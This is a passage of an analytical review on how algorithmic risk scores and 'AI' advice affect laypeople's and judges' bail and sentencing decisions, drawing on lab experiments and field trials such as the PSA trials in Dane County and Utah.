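In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 US participants, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether each of 50 Broward County defendants would reoffend. After each answer, participants saw a forecast from a "computer program", read that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and answered again. This let the researchers count how often participants changed their answers.

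Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%) after seeing the program's advice. This understates the program's influence because they had already agreed with it 71.7% of the time. They initially disagreed with it in 1,458 cases, and the advice reduced that number by 290, or about one in five. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the program's.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to follow the program when it predicts no new crime. But participants predicted new crimes much more often than the program did, so they had more opportunities to change their minds in that direction. When they disagreed with the program, they were somewhat more likely to adopt its prediction if it predicted a new crime (80 of 309 disagreements, or 26%) than if it predicted none (210 of 1,149, or 18%).

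In follow-up experiments with 20 people per group, participants did not follow the program more when they learned after every case what the defendant had really done, or when they earned money for correct answers. When they earned money for agreeing with the program, they changed their answers about twice as often. People can therefore defer more to a tool without thinking more highly of it, which matters if judges follow scores to protect themselves from blame.

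People relied on the score much more in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019). Green and Chen trained an algorithm on US court records and asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Some workers saw the defendant's profile and the algorithm's score, and others saw only the profile. On average, the estimates of those who saw the score were 61% of the way from the other group's estimates to the score.

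The researchers graded each estimate from 0 to 1 by how close it came to what happened. The average grade was 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, but the score alone would have earned 0.807. Of the participants who saw the score, 64% did worse than they would have by copying it, and 24% did better. On average, these people deferred too little. They also had trouble telling when to defer. The more confident participants were, the less accurate they tended to be, and their opinions of the algorithm's accuracy had no clear relation to how well it had done on their 25 cases. (That is a small number of cases to judge it by.)

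Participants used the score differently for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than the estimates of people who had not seen it, participants moved 68% of the way toward it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it was lower, they moved about 60% of the way for both. They also predicted a risk above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

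Race had no significant effect on these departures from the score once Green and Chen accounted for other facts about the defendants. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more prior arrests and convictions or a missed court date, and Black defendants in the data had more of these on average. But the algorithm had already counted those facts, so participants were counting them twice. A judge who raises Keller's risk because he missed court last year would make the same mistake, since the PSA already gave him points for that.

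### From the forecast to the decision

Judges deciding bail also have to consider the harm of jailing someone, so a more accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether a score changes how heavily people weigh risk against other concerns. They assigned 2,140 participants to either bail cases or applications for government home-improvement loans. Some participants estimated risk and others made the decisions, with or without a score.

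The researchers had one group estimate risk and another make decisions, because asking the decision-makers about risk would have made them think about it more. They used the first group's average estimate as a stand-in for the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

In the bail cases, showing participants the score slightly lowered their average risk estimate and their detention rate, which fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. It also made their decisions depend more on risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, people who saw a score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain the defendant, and at 60% they were 8.7 points more likely to. In simulations, this change lowered detention rates for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points because the rate fell more for white defendants. Participants did not seem to notice the change, and those who had seen a score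 expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

Even a perfectly accurate score could make a judge care more about risk and less about everything else. This isn't automation bias, because there is no correct weight for risk in a bail decision.

However, the researchers never measured what the decision-makers themselves thought the risk was, which weakens the evidence. If seeing the same score makes people's estimates more alike, the group average will be closer to each person's estimate. Decisions will then appear to depend more on risk even if nobody weighs it differently. The loan results raise a similar doubt. The score cut the average estimate of loan risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate hardly changed. Green and Chen infer that the score made people more cautious, but the decision-makers may never have thought the risk was as high as 38.5%.

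### Changing the score on purpose

Experimenters can measure the effect of a wrong score more directly by altering the score. In a second experiment with the 40 COMPAS profiles, one group saw each defendant's real score lowered by three points and another saw it raised by three, within the limits of the scale. Participants' own scores then averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The displayed scores differed by at most six points between the groups, so the 2.08-point gap in participants' scores was at least a third of the gap in the scores they saw.

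At least one group was therefore following wrong scores. But a layperson who sees only a defendant's age, sex, race, charge and criminal history has little chance of noticing that a 7 should be a 4. The experiment is good evidence that scores influence people and that an error in the score carries over into their judgment, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias.

### A false assessment from an "AI"

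In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave participants enough information to notice an error. They based their procedure on RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. Officials see RisCanvi's assessment, then confirm or modify it, and they rarely modify it. Participants in the experiment judged guilt instead of reoffending, so that the researchers could decide the right answer in advance.

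In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. For each case they read seven witness statements that all pointed toward guilt or all pointed toward innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. They also saw a fictitious "Artificial Intelligence system" rate the probability of guilt as high or low. The researchers made this rating agree with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradict them in the third, and they did not tell participants how accurate the system was.

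About half the participants saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or modified it. They then gave their own final judgment after the rating was removed from the screen. The others gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. Everyone could answer low, medium or high. The table shows how many gave the right answer in the third case, where the AI was wrong.

| Step | AI's rating first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
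|---|---|---|
| First answer | 34% (rating on screen) | 66% (rating not yet seen) |
| Second answer | 37% (rating no longer on screen) | 43% (rating on screen) |

The 66% is the baseline because these participants had not yet seen the AI's rating of the case. Participants who saw the wrong rating before judging were right 29 percentage points less often, even though all seven witnesses contradicted the rating.

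When the AI's wrong rating was on the screen, however, only 25 of the 150 participants agreed with it, while 58 gave the right answer and 67 chose "medium". Counting only the people who agreed with the AI would therefore miss much of its effect.

Agudo and colleagues count "medium" as an error because the witness statements were clear. But the AI had been right twice, so participants had some reason to take its disagreement seriously, and choosing "medium" may have seemed a reasonable compromise. A similar compromise in a bail decision could still harm a defendant, since a judge who correctly sees him as low-risk might move him to medium because of a faulty score and add conditions he doesn't need.

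Deferring to the AI also helped when it was right. Of the people who saw its rating before judging, 63% got both of the first two cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, mostly from Mexico and Spain. They judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. The researchers removed the ambiguous witness statements to make the right answers more obvious. Participants gave their own judgments of the probability of guilt, from 0 (low) to 100 (high). The table shows the averages.

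| Witnesses pointed to | AI's rating | Judged before seeing it | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | Wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Innocence | Right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilt | Right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong ratings from the AI moved participants' judgments by 9 or 10 points, but the average judgments stayed on the correct side of the scale. Correct ratings made no significant difference, perhaps because the cases were easy to judge without help. About a quarter of participants agreed with the AI in at least one of the three cases where it was wrong.

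### Does it help to judge first?

Agudo and colleagues' results support the claim that people are less accurate after seeing wrong support from an AI. The paper also concludes that such support does more harm when people see it before making their own judgment, but the group that judged first did better only in the answers it gave before seeing the AI's rating. After that group saw the rating, its accuracy fell from 66% to 43%. The other group's final answers were 37% accurate, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

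The same thing happened in the second experiment. With the AI's rating on the screen, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others got all three misleading cases right. So those who judged first gave up their initial answers readily enough that the order made little difference.

Other experiments suggest that it can matter whether people make their own judgment before seeing a tool's advice. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing an AI's suggestion followed fewer of its wrong suggestions. They also cite another experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people estimated defendants' risk most accurately if they made their own estimate before seeing the score. An experiment with judges would need to compare their final decisions, because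 those affect the defendant.

### Obvious errors and plausible ones

How often people follow wrong advice also depends on the kind of error. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, used three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, judging from a photo whether someone was over 21, and predicting whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. They first had 305 people do the tasks without help to find out which cases most people get wrong.

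They then made decision aids by reversing some of the correct answers. Some aids were wrong on cases that most people get wrong, some on cases that most people get right, and some at random. A new group of 596 people practiced with one of the aids on 25 cases, learning the right answer each time, and then did another 25 for money. Participants always gave an answer before seeing the advice.

When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 43% of the time if the aid made human-like errors and 26% of the time if it made errors that most people would avoid. The difference was larger when participants had been right and the advice was wrong. Statistical estimates that combine all three tasks imply that participants then gave up a correct answer about 34% of the time with the aid that made human-like errors and 12% of the time with the other aid.

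Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people trust a machine more if it makes mistakes like their own. A simpler explanation is that human-like errors occur in hard cases. Someone who has the right answer to a question that most people get wrong may not be very sure of it and so may give it up more easily.

In the reoffending task, many of these human-like errors probably weren't errors of judgment. Most people guess wrong about a defendant when his record is misleading, for example when a man with many convictions stays out of trouble. Nothing in his profile shows that advice predicting he will reoffend is wrong, so following it isn't automation bias. An attentive judge would have a better chance of catching the other kind of error, because the available facts clearly contradict the advice. People followed that advice only about one time in eight, but they had just practiced spotting the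 aid's mistakes and had as much time as they wanted.

### Anchoring or belief in the tool?

The experimenters who altered the COMPAS scores attributed the whole effect to anchoring, but belief in the software would have produced the same result. They had no group that saw the same numbers with a different description.

Agudo and colleagues also suspect anchoring, in which the rating becomes the starting point for a person's thinking. Anchoring would explain why the wrong rating still influenced participants' judgments after it had left the screen. But it should be weaker in people who have already committed to an answer, and participants who had done so ended up about as inaccurate as the others. That suggests they treated the AI's rating as evidence. However, participants' stated confidence in the AI did not affect the results, so if they believed its rating, the confidence questions did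 not capture that belief.

The study of human-like errors provides better evidence that belief matters. People were about 18 percentage points more likely to accept contradictory advice from aids that were right 84% of the time than from less accurate ones. This is partly because a more accurate aid gives more correct advice, which is easier to accept. But participants also rated these aids as more accurate, so they had learned something about which advice to trust. Anchoring alone wouldn't produce that difference, since a yes-or-no answer looks the same whether it comes from a good aid or a poor one.

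### From online participants to judges

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) compared 541 online workers with 68 people recruited for their background, including data scientists, criminology students and professionals from Catalonia's justice department. The participants, most of them laypeople, estimated the risk of violent reoffending in 11 cases based on real prisoners. Most then saw the prediction of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their estimate.

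People with a background in criminology or the prison system revised 37% of their predictions, online workers about 26% and data scientists 13%. Knowing the field therefore did not make people ignore the tool. Some of the professionals thought, despite instructions to the contrary, that they were using the RisCanvi they knew from work. Their experience with RisCanvi may have affected how much they relied on the tool in the study.

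Participants' predictions usually became more accurate when they revised them after seeing the tool's. The average AUC of the specially recruited participants rose from 0.64 to 0.71, and in one group of online workers it rose from 0.58 to 0.67. But the 17 online workers in the same round who never saw the tool's predictions reached 0.65. Portela and colleagues suggest that the workers who did see them may have put less effort into their first answers because they expected help. If so, the improvement from first to second answer is larger than the benefit of the tool.

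The table compares the designs. Only the experiments with altered advice can show directly what happens when someone makes a tool wrong on purpose.

| Experiment | Participants | How researchers described the source | Error planted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered COMPAS scores | US online workers | Software that uses machine learning | Scores lowered or raised by 3 points | Average ratings of 3.88 and 5.96 |
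| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019 | 103 US laypeople, mostly former jurors | Computer program, right 68% of the time | None | Changed 7.6% of predictions |
| Green and Chen, 2019 | 554 US online workers | Risk score algorithm | None | More accurate with the score, but less accurate than the score alone |
| Green and Chen, 2021 | 2,140 US online workers | Risk assessment algorithm, with its accuracy | None | Bail decisions depended more on risk |
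| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 laypeople in Spain | Artificial intelligence system | Wrong in 1 of 3 cases | 37% right after seeing it, 66% before |
| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | 260 Spanish-speaking laypeople | Artificial intelligence system | Wrong in 3 of 9 cases | Judgments 9–10 points closer to the wrong rating |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022 | 596 US laypeople | Machine | Wrong in 16–40% of cases | Followed plausible errors more than obvious ones |
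| Portela and colleagues | 541 online workers, 68 specialists and students | Algorithm | None | Accuracy usually improved after revision |

The descriptions range from "computer program" to "Artificial Intelligence system", but comparing the rows can't show whether the description affects how much people follow the advice. The experiments also differ in their tasks, answer scales and accuracy of advice, and within each experiment everyone who received advice read the same kind of description.

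Researchers disagree about how well laypeople can stand in for professionals. Agudo and colleagues justify their sample partly by citing Green and Chen's 2021 study as evidence that the two groups behave alike. But Green and Chen write that practitioners differ from laypeople in numerous ways, although judges share many of the same biases. Portela and colleagues found that their specially recruited participants were generally more accurate than online workers, but a later group of 14 professionals was not initially more accurate than those workers.

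Experiments with laypeople can show what can go wrong, such as people counting a prior conviction twice or abandoning a correct answer after seeing a different one from a machine. Researchers can also plant errors in the advice without putting a real defendant in jail. But the rates at which laypeople make these mistakes don't carry over to judges. Even among laypeople, the share who followed wrong advice depended heavily on how obvious the error was and what answers they could choose from. Judges also know more about the cases, have to answer for their decisions, and may have used the same tool for years.

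The planted errors also differ from many that could occur in court. These experimenters changed the tool's output, while a real score may be wrong because of a mistake in the facts behind it, as with Keller's dismissed drug charge. A judge would have to notice the mistake by connecting a lawyer's remark with one line of the printout, and then work out how much the score should change.

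## How much do scores change the decisions of real judges?

Two randomized trials of the PSA, one in Dane County, Wisconsin, and one in Utah, gave judges the scores in some cases but not in others. In both, judges agreed with the tool's recommendation about six percentage points more often when they could see it.

### One commissioner in Dane County

In the Dane County trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received the PSA printout only in even-numbered cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled, and counted only each person's first arrest.

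Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, report that one court commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of first appearances during the trial. We can therefore learn a lot from the 1,891 cases about how Hanson used the scores, but very little about how judges in general use them.

The printout was hard to ignore. Hanson often asked the lawyers to explain why they disagreed with it, and he usually mentioned it when he announced his decision. If nobody else brought it up, the court employee who had calculated the scores often did.

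Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it, then at whether the person had a pending case, and then at the score for a new arrest. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought was too crude. He also paid less attention to the recommendation, because he suspected it came from a hurried debate about community standards rather than evidence. But he liked the PSA overall and called it "the best tool I have". He said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail.

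Imai and colleagues concluded that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. He released 705 people on a signed promise in the group with printouts (about 74%) and 705 in the group without (about 75%). But his agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% without the printout to 75.5% with it.

Both results are correct because the printout made him more lenient in some cases and stricter in others. When the recommendation was release on a promise, seeing it raised the share of people he released on a promise from 85% to 89%. When the recommendation was cash bail, seeing it lowered the share he released on a promise from 57% to 48%. The two changes affected similar numbers of people, so they canceled out in the total.

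Even when he had the PSA printout, Hanson rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write in their review that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but 70% is how often Hanson's decisions matched recommendations he could not see.

Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. The PSA doesn't use gender, so if this pattern is real, it came from how Hanson used the scores.

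The results from the full trial are similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the changes in decisions as modest but statistically significant. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 58% were released on a promise when the judge had no printout, and 45% when the judge had one. Most of the difference was a rise in bail of $500 or less, from 19% to 30%.

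### Mistakes with and without the printout

A change in decisions can be an improvement, a mistake or neither. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as a mistake when a judge releases someone on a promise and that person is then arrested again, or when a judge imposes cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested again without it.

Nobody can directly observe which people received cash bail needlessly, but randomization lets researchers measure whether the printout made this more or less common. Because chance decided which cases had a printout, the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a promise should be about the same in both groups. Researchers can count those whom Hanson released that way, and the rest received cash bail needlessly. If a larger share of one group was released on a promise and stayed out of trouble, the share who needlessly received cash bail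 should be smaller by about the same amount.

This calculation can be done by hand from the counts that Imai and colleagues published. Without the printout, 52.4% of people were released on a promise and not arrested again. With it, 53.1% were, so needless cash bail was about 0.7 percentage points less common. Releases followed by a new arrest were also slightly less common with the printout, at 21.3% compared with 22.4%. Together, these differences amount to about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, but the margin of error is roughly seven per 100 in either direction. The printout could therefore have reduced mistakes, increased them or had no effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more elaborate method on slightly updated data and also found no significant change in either kind of mistake.

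They also estimated that the county would have imposed more needless cash bail than Hanson did if it had followed the recommendation in every case. Hanson's decisions were clearly preferable to always following the recommendation if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better.

The researchers acknowledge that this way of counting ignores what people do after they receive cash bail. If someone would be arrested again after release on a promise, cash bail counts as the right decision, even if he posts the money and is arrested anyway.

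Danser and colleagues estimate that bail changes the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people in Dane County, and that the rest would behave the same whatever the commissioner decided. In the full trial, 28% of people in the group with printouts were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

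Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that bail itself hardly deters anyone. The other is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest.

If they are right about bail, outcomes are a poor test of whether Hanson deferred too much, because the arrest rate would have been nearly the same whether he followed only the good scores or only the bad ones. But some defendants were still worse off. Of every 100 people with a new-arrest score of 5, about 13 more had to pay for their release because of the printout, and this did not reduce arrests in the county.

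### Paper files in Utah

A judge might rely more on a score when she has little else to go on. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties where judges make the first bail decision without a hearing. The judge uses an online system to read the charges and the arresting officer's sworn statement, which is usually a paragraph or two. She can also search for the defendant's criminal record. Neither the defendant nor any lawyer has a chance to speak.

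The researchers randomly assigned defendants to have their PSA results included in the file or left out. A defendant who was arrested again stayed in the same group, whereas in Dane County the same person could have a printout at one hearing and none at the next. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. It excludes people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read, so the results may not apply to them.

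Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of all cases without the PSA in the file, they imposed cash bail when the tool's recommendation, hidden from them, was to release. With the PSA in the file, this happened in 46.1% of cases. They released someone against the recommendation in only about 5% of cases in either group.

The table compares the two trials. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and shares, and "released" means that the judge did not require cash bail. (Some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.)

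| Trial | Recommendation | Released when the judge could not see it | Released when the judge could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Release | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah | Release | 20% | 28% |
| Utah | Anything stricter | 15% | 16% |

In Utah, only recommendations to release had a noticeable effect. The overall share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Over the next two years, about 16% of the group without the PSA and 17% of the group with it were arrested again, a difference that could be due to chance.

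Seeing the recommendation raised overall agreement with it from about 42% to 48% among Utah's judges, and from 70% to 76% for Hanson in Dane County. Utah's judges agreed with the tool far less often than Hanson did, but seeing it influenced them about as much. Someone with only the agreement rates would probably have concluded that Hanson was much more deferential.

Utah's judges required cash bail from 72% of the people recommended for release, so the lack of a hearing evidently did not make them follow the tool blindly. But the comparison doesn't show that hearings make no difference, because the two places also differ in their laws, their judges and how they turn scores into recommendations.

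### Before and after in Virginia

Most courts adopt a tool without running a trial. Researchers then look for a comparison that resembles one, which is called a quasi-experiment.

The simplest way to measure a tool's effect is to compare decisions before and after it arrived, but courts often change several things at once. Greiner and colleagues report that in the years around the PSA's introduction, Dane County also cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, started sending text reminders of court dates, and stopped requiring drug tests of every released defendant. Someone who compared jail time before and after could easily have credited the PSA with the effect of the shorter wait.

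Other researchers compare people just above and just below a cutoff, which was between 9 and 10 points in Virginia's pilot. These people are otherwise much alike, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the recommendation. Researchers can learn little this way about people far from the cutoff, such as someone with 3 points whom a judge would have put on probation anyway.

Quasi-experiments vary a lot in quality. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, who combined 22 studies and found that risk tools reduced incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but a court that had been locking up half of its defendants would lock up about 39% instead. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect.

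In one of the more careful studies, Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia introduced its worksheet, people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones. These changes partly canceled out, as in Dane County. The economists found no robust evidence that the new pattern reduced reoffending.

Judges did not apply the scores evenly. The worksheet gives young people more points because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges were systematically lenient with them. A sentence is a punishment as well as a way to prevent crime, and judges have long considered young people less blameworthy. A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old, even though this looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime.

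Stevenson and Doleac also roughly simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have been incarcerated, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. Legislators had wanted to divert low-risk offenders from prison, so by that standard the judges deferred too little.

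The worksheet's influence also faded over time. If judges had gradually become complacent, one would expect its influence to have grown. However, this is only one state's experience, and the forms stayed in the file, so judges could return to them.

The Tulane study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions reports a stronger effect, with the worksheet markedly cutting jail time for low-risk offenders. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. The Tulane result concerns people whom the worksheet recommended for an alternative punishment, while Stevenson and Doleac also counted people with higher scores, whose sentences grew longer. The worksheet could therefore have had a large effect on the first group but a small effect on the average sentence.

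The comparison groups also differ. Stevenson and Doleac could compare sentences with those from before the worksheet existed. Everyone in the Tulane sample had a score, so the researchers had to compare people who received the recommendation with people who did not. Low-risk offenders would tend to get lighter sentences even without a score, since judges can see a short criminal record for themselves. The more a study of this kind removes that difference, for example by looking only at people near the cutoff, the more convincing it is. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison is a more direct measure of how much the tool's arrival changed sentencing as a whole.

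### Judges who override

Hanson and judges in Utah, Virginia and Kentucky often departed from the recommendations, but that doesn't show whether they were right to. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied overrides by 62 bail judges.

They used the court's random assignment of cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released many more than others. They could therefore partly check a strict judge's decisions against what happened when more lenient judges released similar defendants.

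In the 2023 version of their paper, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The researchers then collected details from the case files that the judges knew but the algorithm did not, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the more successful judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict trouble particularly well. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful group is very small and the results are only tentative evidence of what good overrides look like.

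These results suggest that most judges would predict better if they deferred more. They seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the human did at least as well as the tool. But Hanson could have been one of the minority who override well, or the PSA could have predicted poorly in his county. The studies also used different standards. Angelova and colleagues judged overrides by the defendants' later misconduct, but a judge who releases a single parent despite a high score may be knowingly accepting the risk.

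A study of overrides also misses automation bias, because it leaves out the recommendations that a judge wrongly accepted. The same judge could override one recommendation because of an irrelevant address, then overlook a relevant fact in the next case because the score seemed reasonable.

### The same score for a rich and a poor defendant

Field studies usually involve few judges or judges who see different defendants. A survey experiment can present the same case to hundreds of judges, but their answers don't affect a real defendant. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran such an experiment in 2020 with 340 judges with sentencing experience.

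The judges read about an invented defendant and chose a sentence. The researchers randomly varied whether he was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the file included a risk assessment. Including the assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one.

The assessment was the same for both men, so its content can't explain the difference. Judges may have taken the poor man's risk as a sign of danger and the affluent man's risk as something that treatment or a supportive family could manage. Averaging over both men would have made the assessment's effect look much smaller than it was for either.

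The researchers did not plant wrong scores, so the experiment doesn't test for automation bias.

### Agreement rates from Spain

Officials in Spain seem to override risk tools much less often. Prison staff in Catalonia reportedly change the risk level from RisCanvi, their tool for assessing inmates, in only about 3% of cases. Spanish police reportedly keep the level from VioGén in about 95% of cases. VioGén estimates the risk that someone who has abused a partner will do so again, and police use it to decide how much protection the victim needs.

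The RisCanvi figure comes from a 2021 investigation by the newspaper La Vanguardia. The VioGén figure became widely known through a 2022 external audit by the organization Eticas. Both figures measure how often officials agreed with the tool, and neither source had a comparison group of officials who did not see the tool's result.

Much of the agreement could be coincidence. If an official and the tool each rated 90% of people as low-risk, they would agree in 82% of cases even if the ratings were unrelated (both low in 81% and both high in 1%).

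The way these systems work also increases agreement with their scores. Prison staff answer many of RisCanvi's questions about an inmate, so their opinion shapes the score before they confirm it. An official who thinks an inmate is dangerous may have given answers that lead to a high score. In VioGén, police can raise the risk level but not lower it, so a case counts as agreement even when the officer considers the level too high.

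The figures still justify a closer look, because an official who changes 3 assessments in 100 may be checking carefully and finding few problems, or may be clicking "confirm" without reading. Researchers could find out which by planting obvious errors. The officials in both systems are not judges, and they handle the form as part of a routine, with no lawyer there to argue that it is wrong.

### Is there over-reliance?

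Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and that it should calm fears of automation bias. They base this on the small effects in the field, the frequent overrides and the fading influence of the worksheet in Virginia.

Utah's judges rejected most recommendations to release. In Dane County, the judges who later reviewed bail could also use the printouts, but Greiner and colleagues report that few chose to. None of these studies shows a court in which the score decides the case. Agreement rose by six points, far less than it would have if judges commonly adopted whatever recommendation they saw.

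But none of these studies identified which scores were wrong, and a small average influence can include serious mistakes. Suppose 3% of Dane County's printouts contained an error in the defendant's record, and each error led Hanson to make a bad decision he would otherwise have avoided. His rate of bad decisions would have risen by three percentage points, well within the trial's margin of error of about seven. A 3% error rate in the printouts is plausible, since about 9% of the worksheets in Virginia's pilot study had missing information, mistakes or question marks.

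Good and bad effects can also cancel out. The printout may have stopped Hanson from jailing some people on a hunch and led him to demand money from others because of a poor score. His total number of mistakes would then stay the same, even though automation bias had harmed the second group. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed cases with a cash bail recommendation separately from those with a release recommendation, and found no clear improvement in either set. This makes large opposite effects between the two sets less likely, but it can't rule them out within each set.

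The evidence also comes from few judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Dane County trial as reasonably powered because it has 1,891 cases and new arrests and missed court dates are common. That is fair for conclusions about Hanson, but estimating how many judges over-rely on scores requires a sample of many judges, and this trial had effectively one. If one commissioner in ten followed scores blindly, a trial with a single commissioner would most likely miss it.

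The design of a trial may change how a judge responds. Hanson told the researchers that as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing the hidden scores. If he used those guesses in the odd-numbered cases, the PSA influenced his decisions in both groups of cases, and the difference between the groups understates its effect. Imai and colleagues report evidence that a printout in one case did not affect decisions in others, though gradual learning over many months could be hard to detect.

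A judge in a trial of the tool also sees it in only half of her cases. Deciding the rest without it keeps her in practice, which may protect her from the dependence that could develop if it were always there. But a printout that appears only sometimes may attract more attention than one in every file. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Lydia Liu argued in 2025 that such design choices can substantially change the measured effect of an algorithm, because people's decisions in one case depend on what they saw in others.

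Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are therefore right that studies of real judges have not found widespread over-reliance. But their conclusion is too reassuring, because the studies were not designed to find judges following wrong scores and would probably have missed it if it was uncommon. The studies are better at detecting the opposite problem, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges overrode a tool when they would have done better to follow it.

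The field studies provide no evidence on the effect of the word "AI" because none of them varied how the tool was labelled. In Dane County, every printout described the tool in the same way, and the files in Utah also used a single description.

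## Why do judges follow some scores and override others?

Hanson and the judges in Utah often rejected the PSA's recommendations, but seeing one still changed some of their decisions. A judge might follow a recommendation because she thinks the tool predicts well. She might also follow it because it is official, which makes her decision easier to defend if police arrest the defendant again. Calling the tool "AI" could make her trust its predictions more, but it would affect how easily she can defend her decision only if it changed how other people see that decision.

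### Old risk levels, new recommendations

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one changed judges' decisions. But Kentucky added recommendations to a tool it already used. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013.

Kentucky's tool was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 to 24 high risk. Judges decided bail by phone, usually in a few minutes and without the defendant on the line. A court employee described the case and could mention the risk level, but did not give the point total.

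On June 8, 2011, a law took effect that recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The risk formula stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Legislators wanted judges to be much more lenient. The law recommended release without money bail in about 90% of cases, but judges had been granting it in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the recommendation would have had to cover scores up to 3 instead of 13.

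Keller would have scored 11 points in Kentucky: 7 for his pending drug charge, 2 for missing court and 2 for his misdemeanor conviction. The law would therefore have recommended releasing him without money bail. If the court employee had been unable to verify his address, he would have had 13 points and the same recommendation. A 14th point, for having no verified means of support, would have made him high-risk, and the judge would have heard no recommendation.

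Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants.

She then looked at marginal cases, those close to the cutoff between 13 and 14 points. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges granted release without money bail just below each cutoff than just above it.

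| Cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

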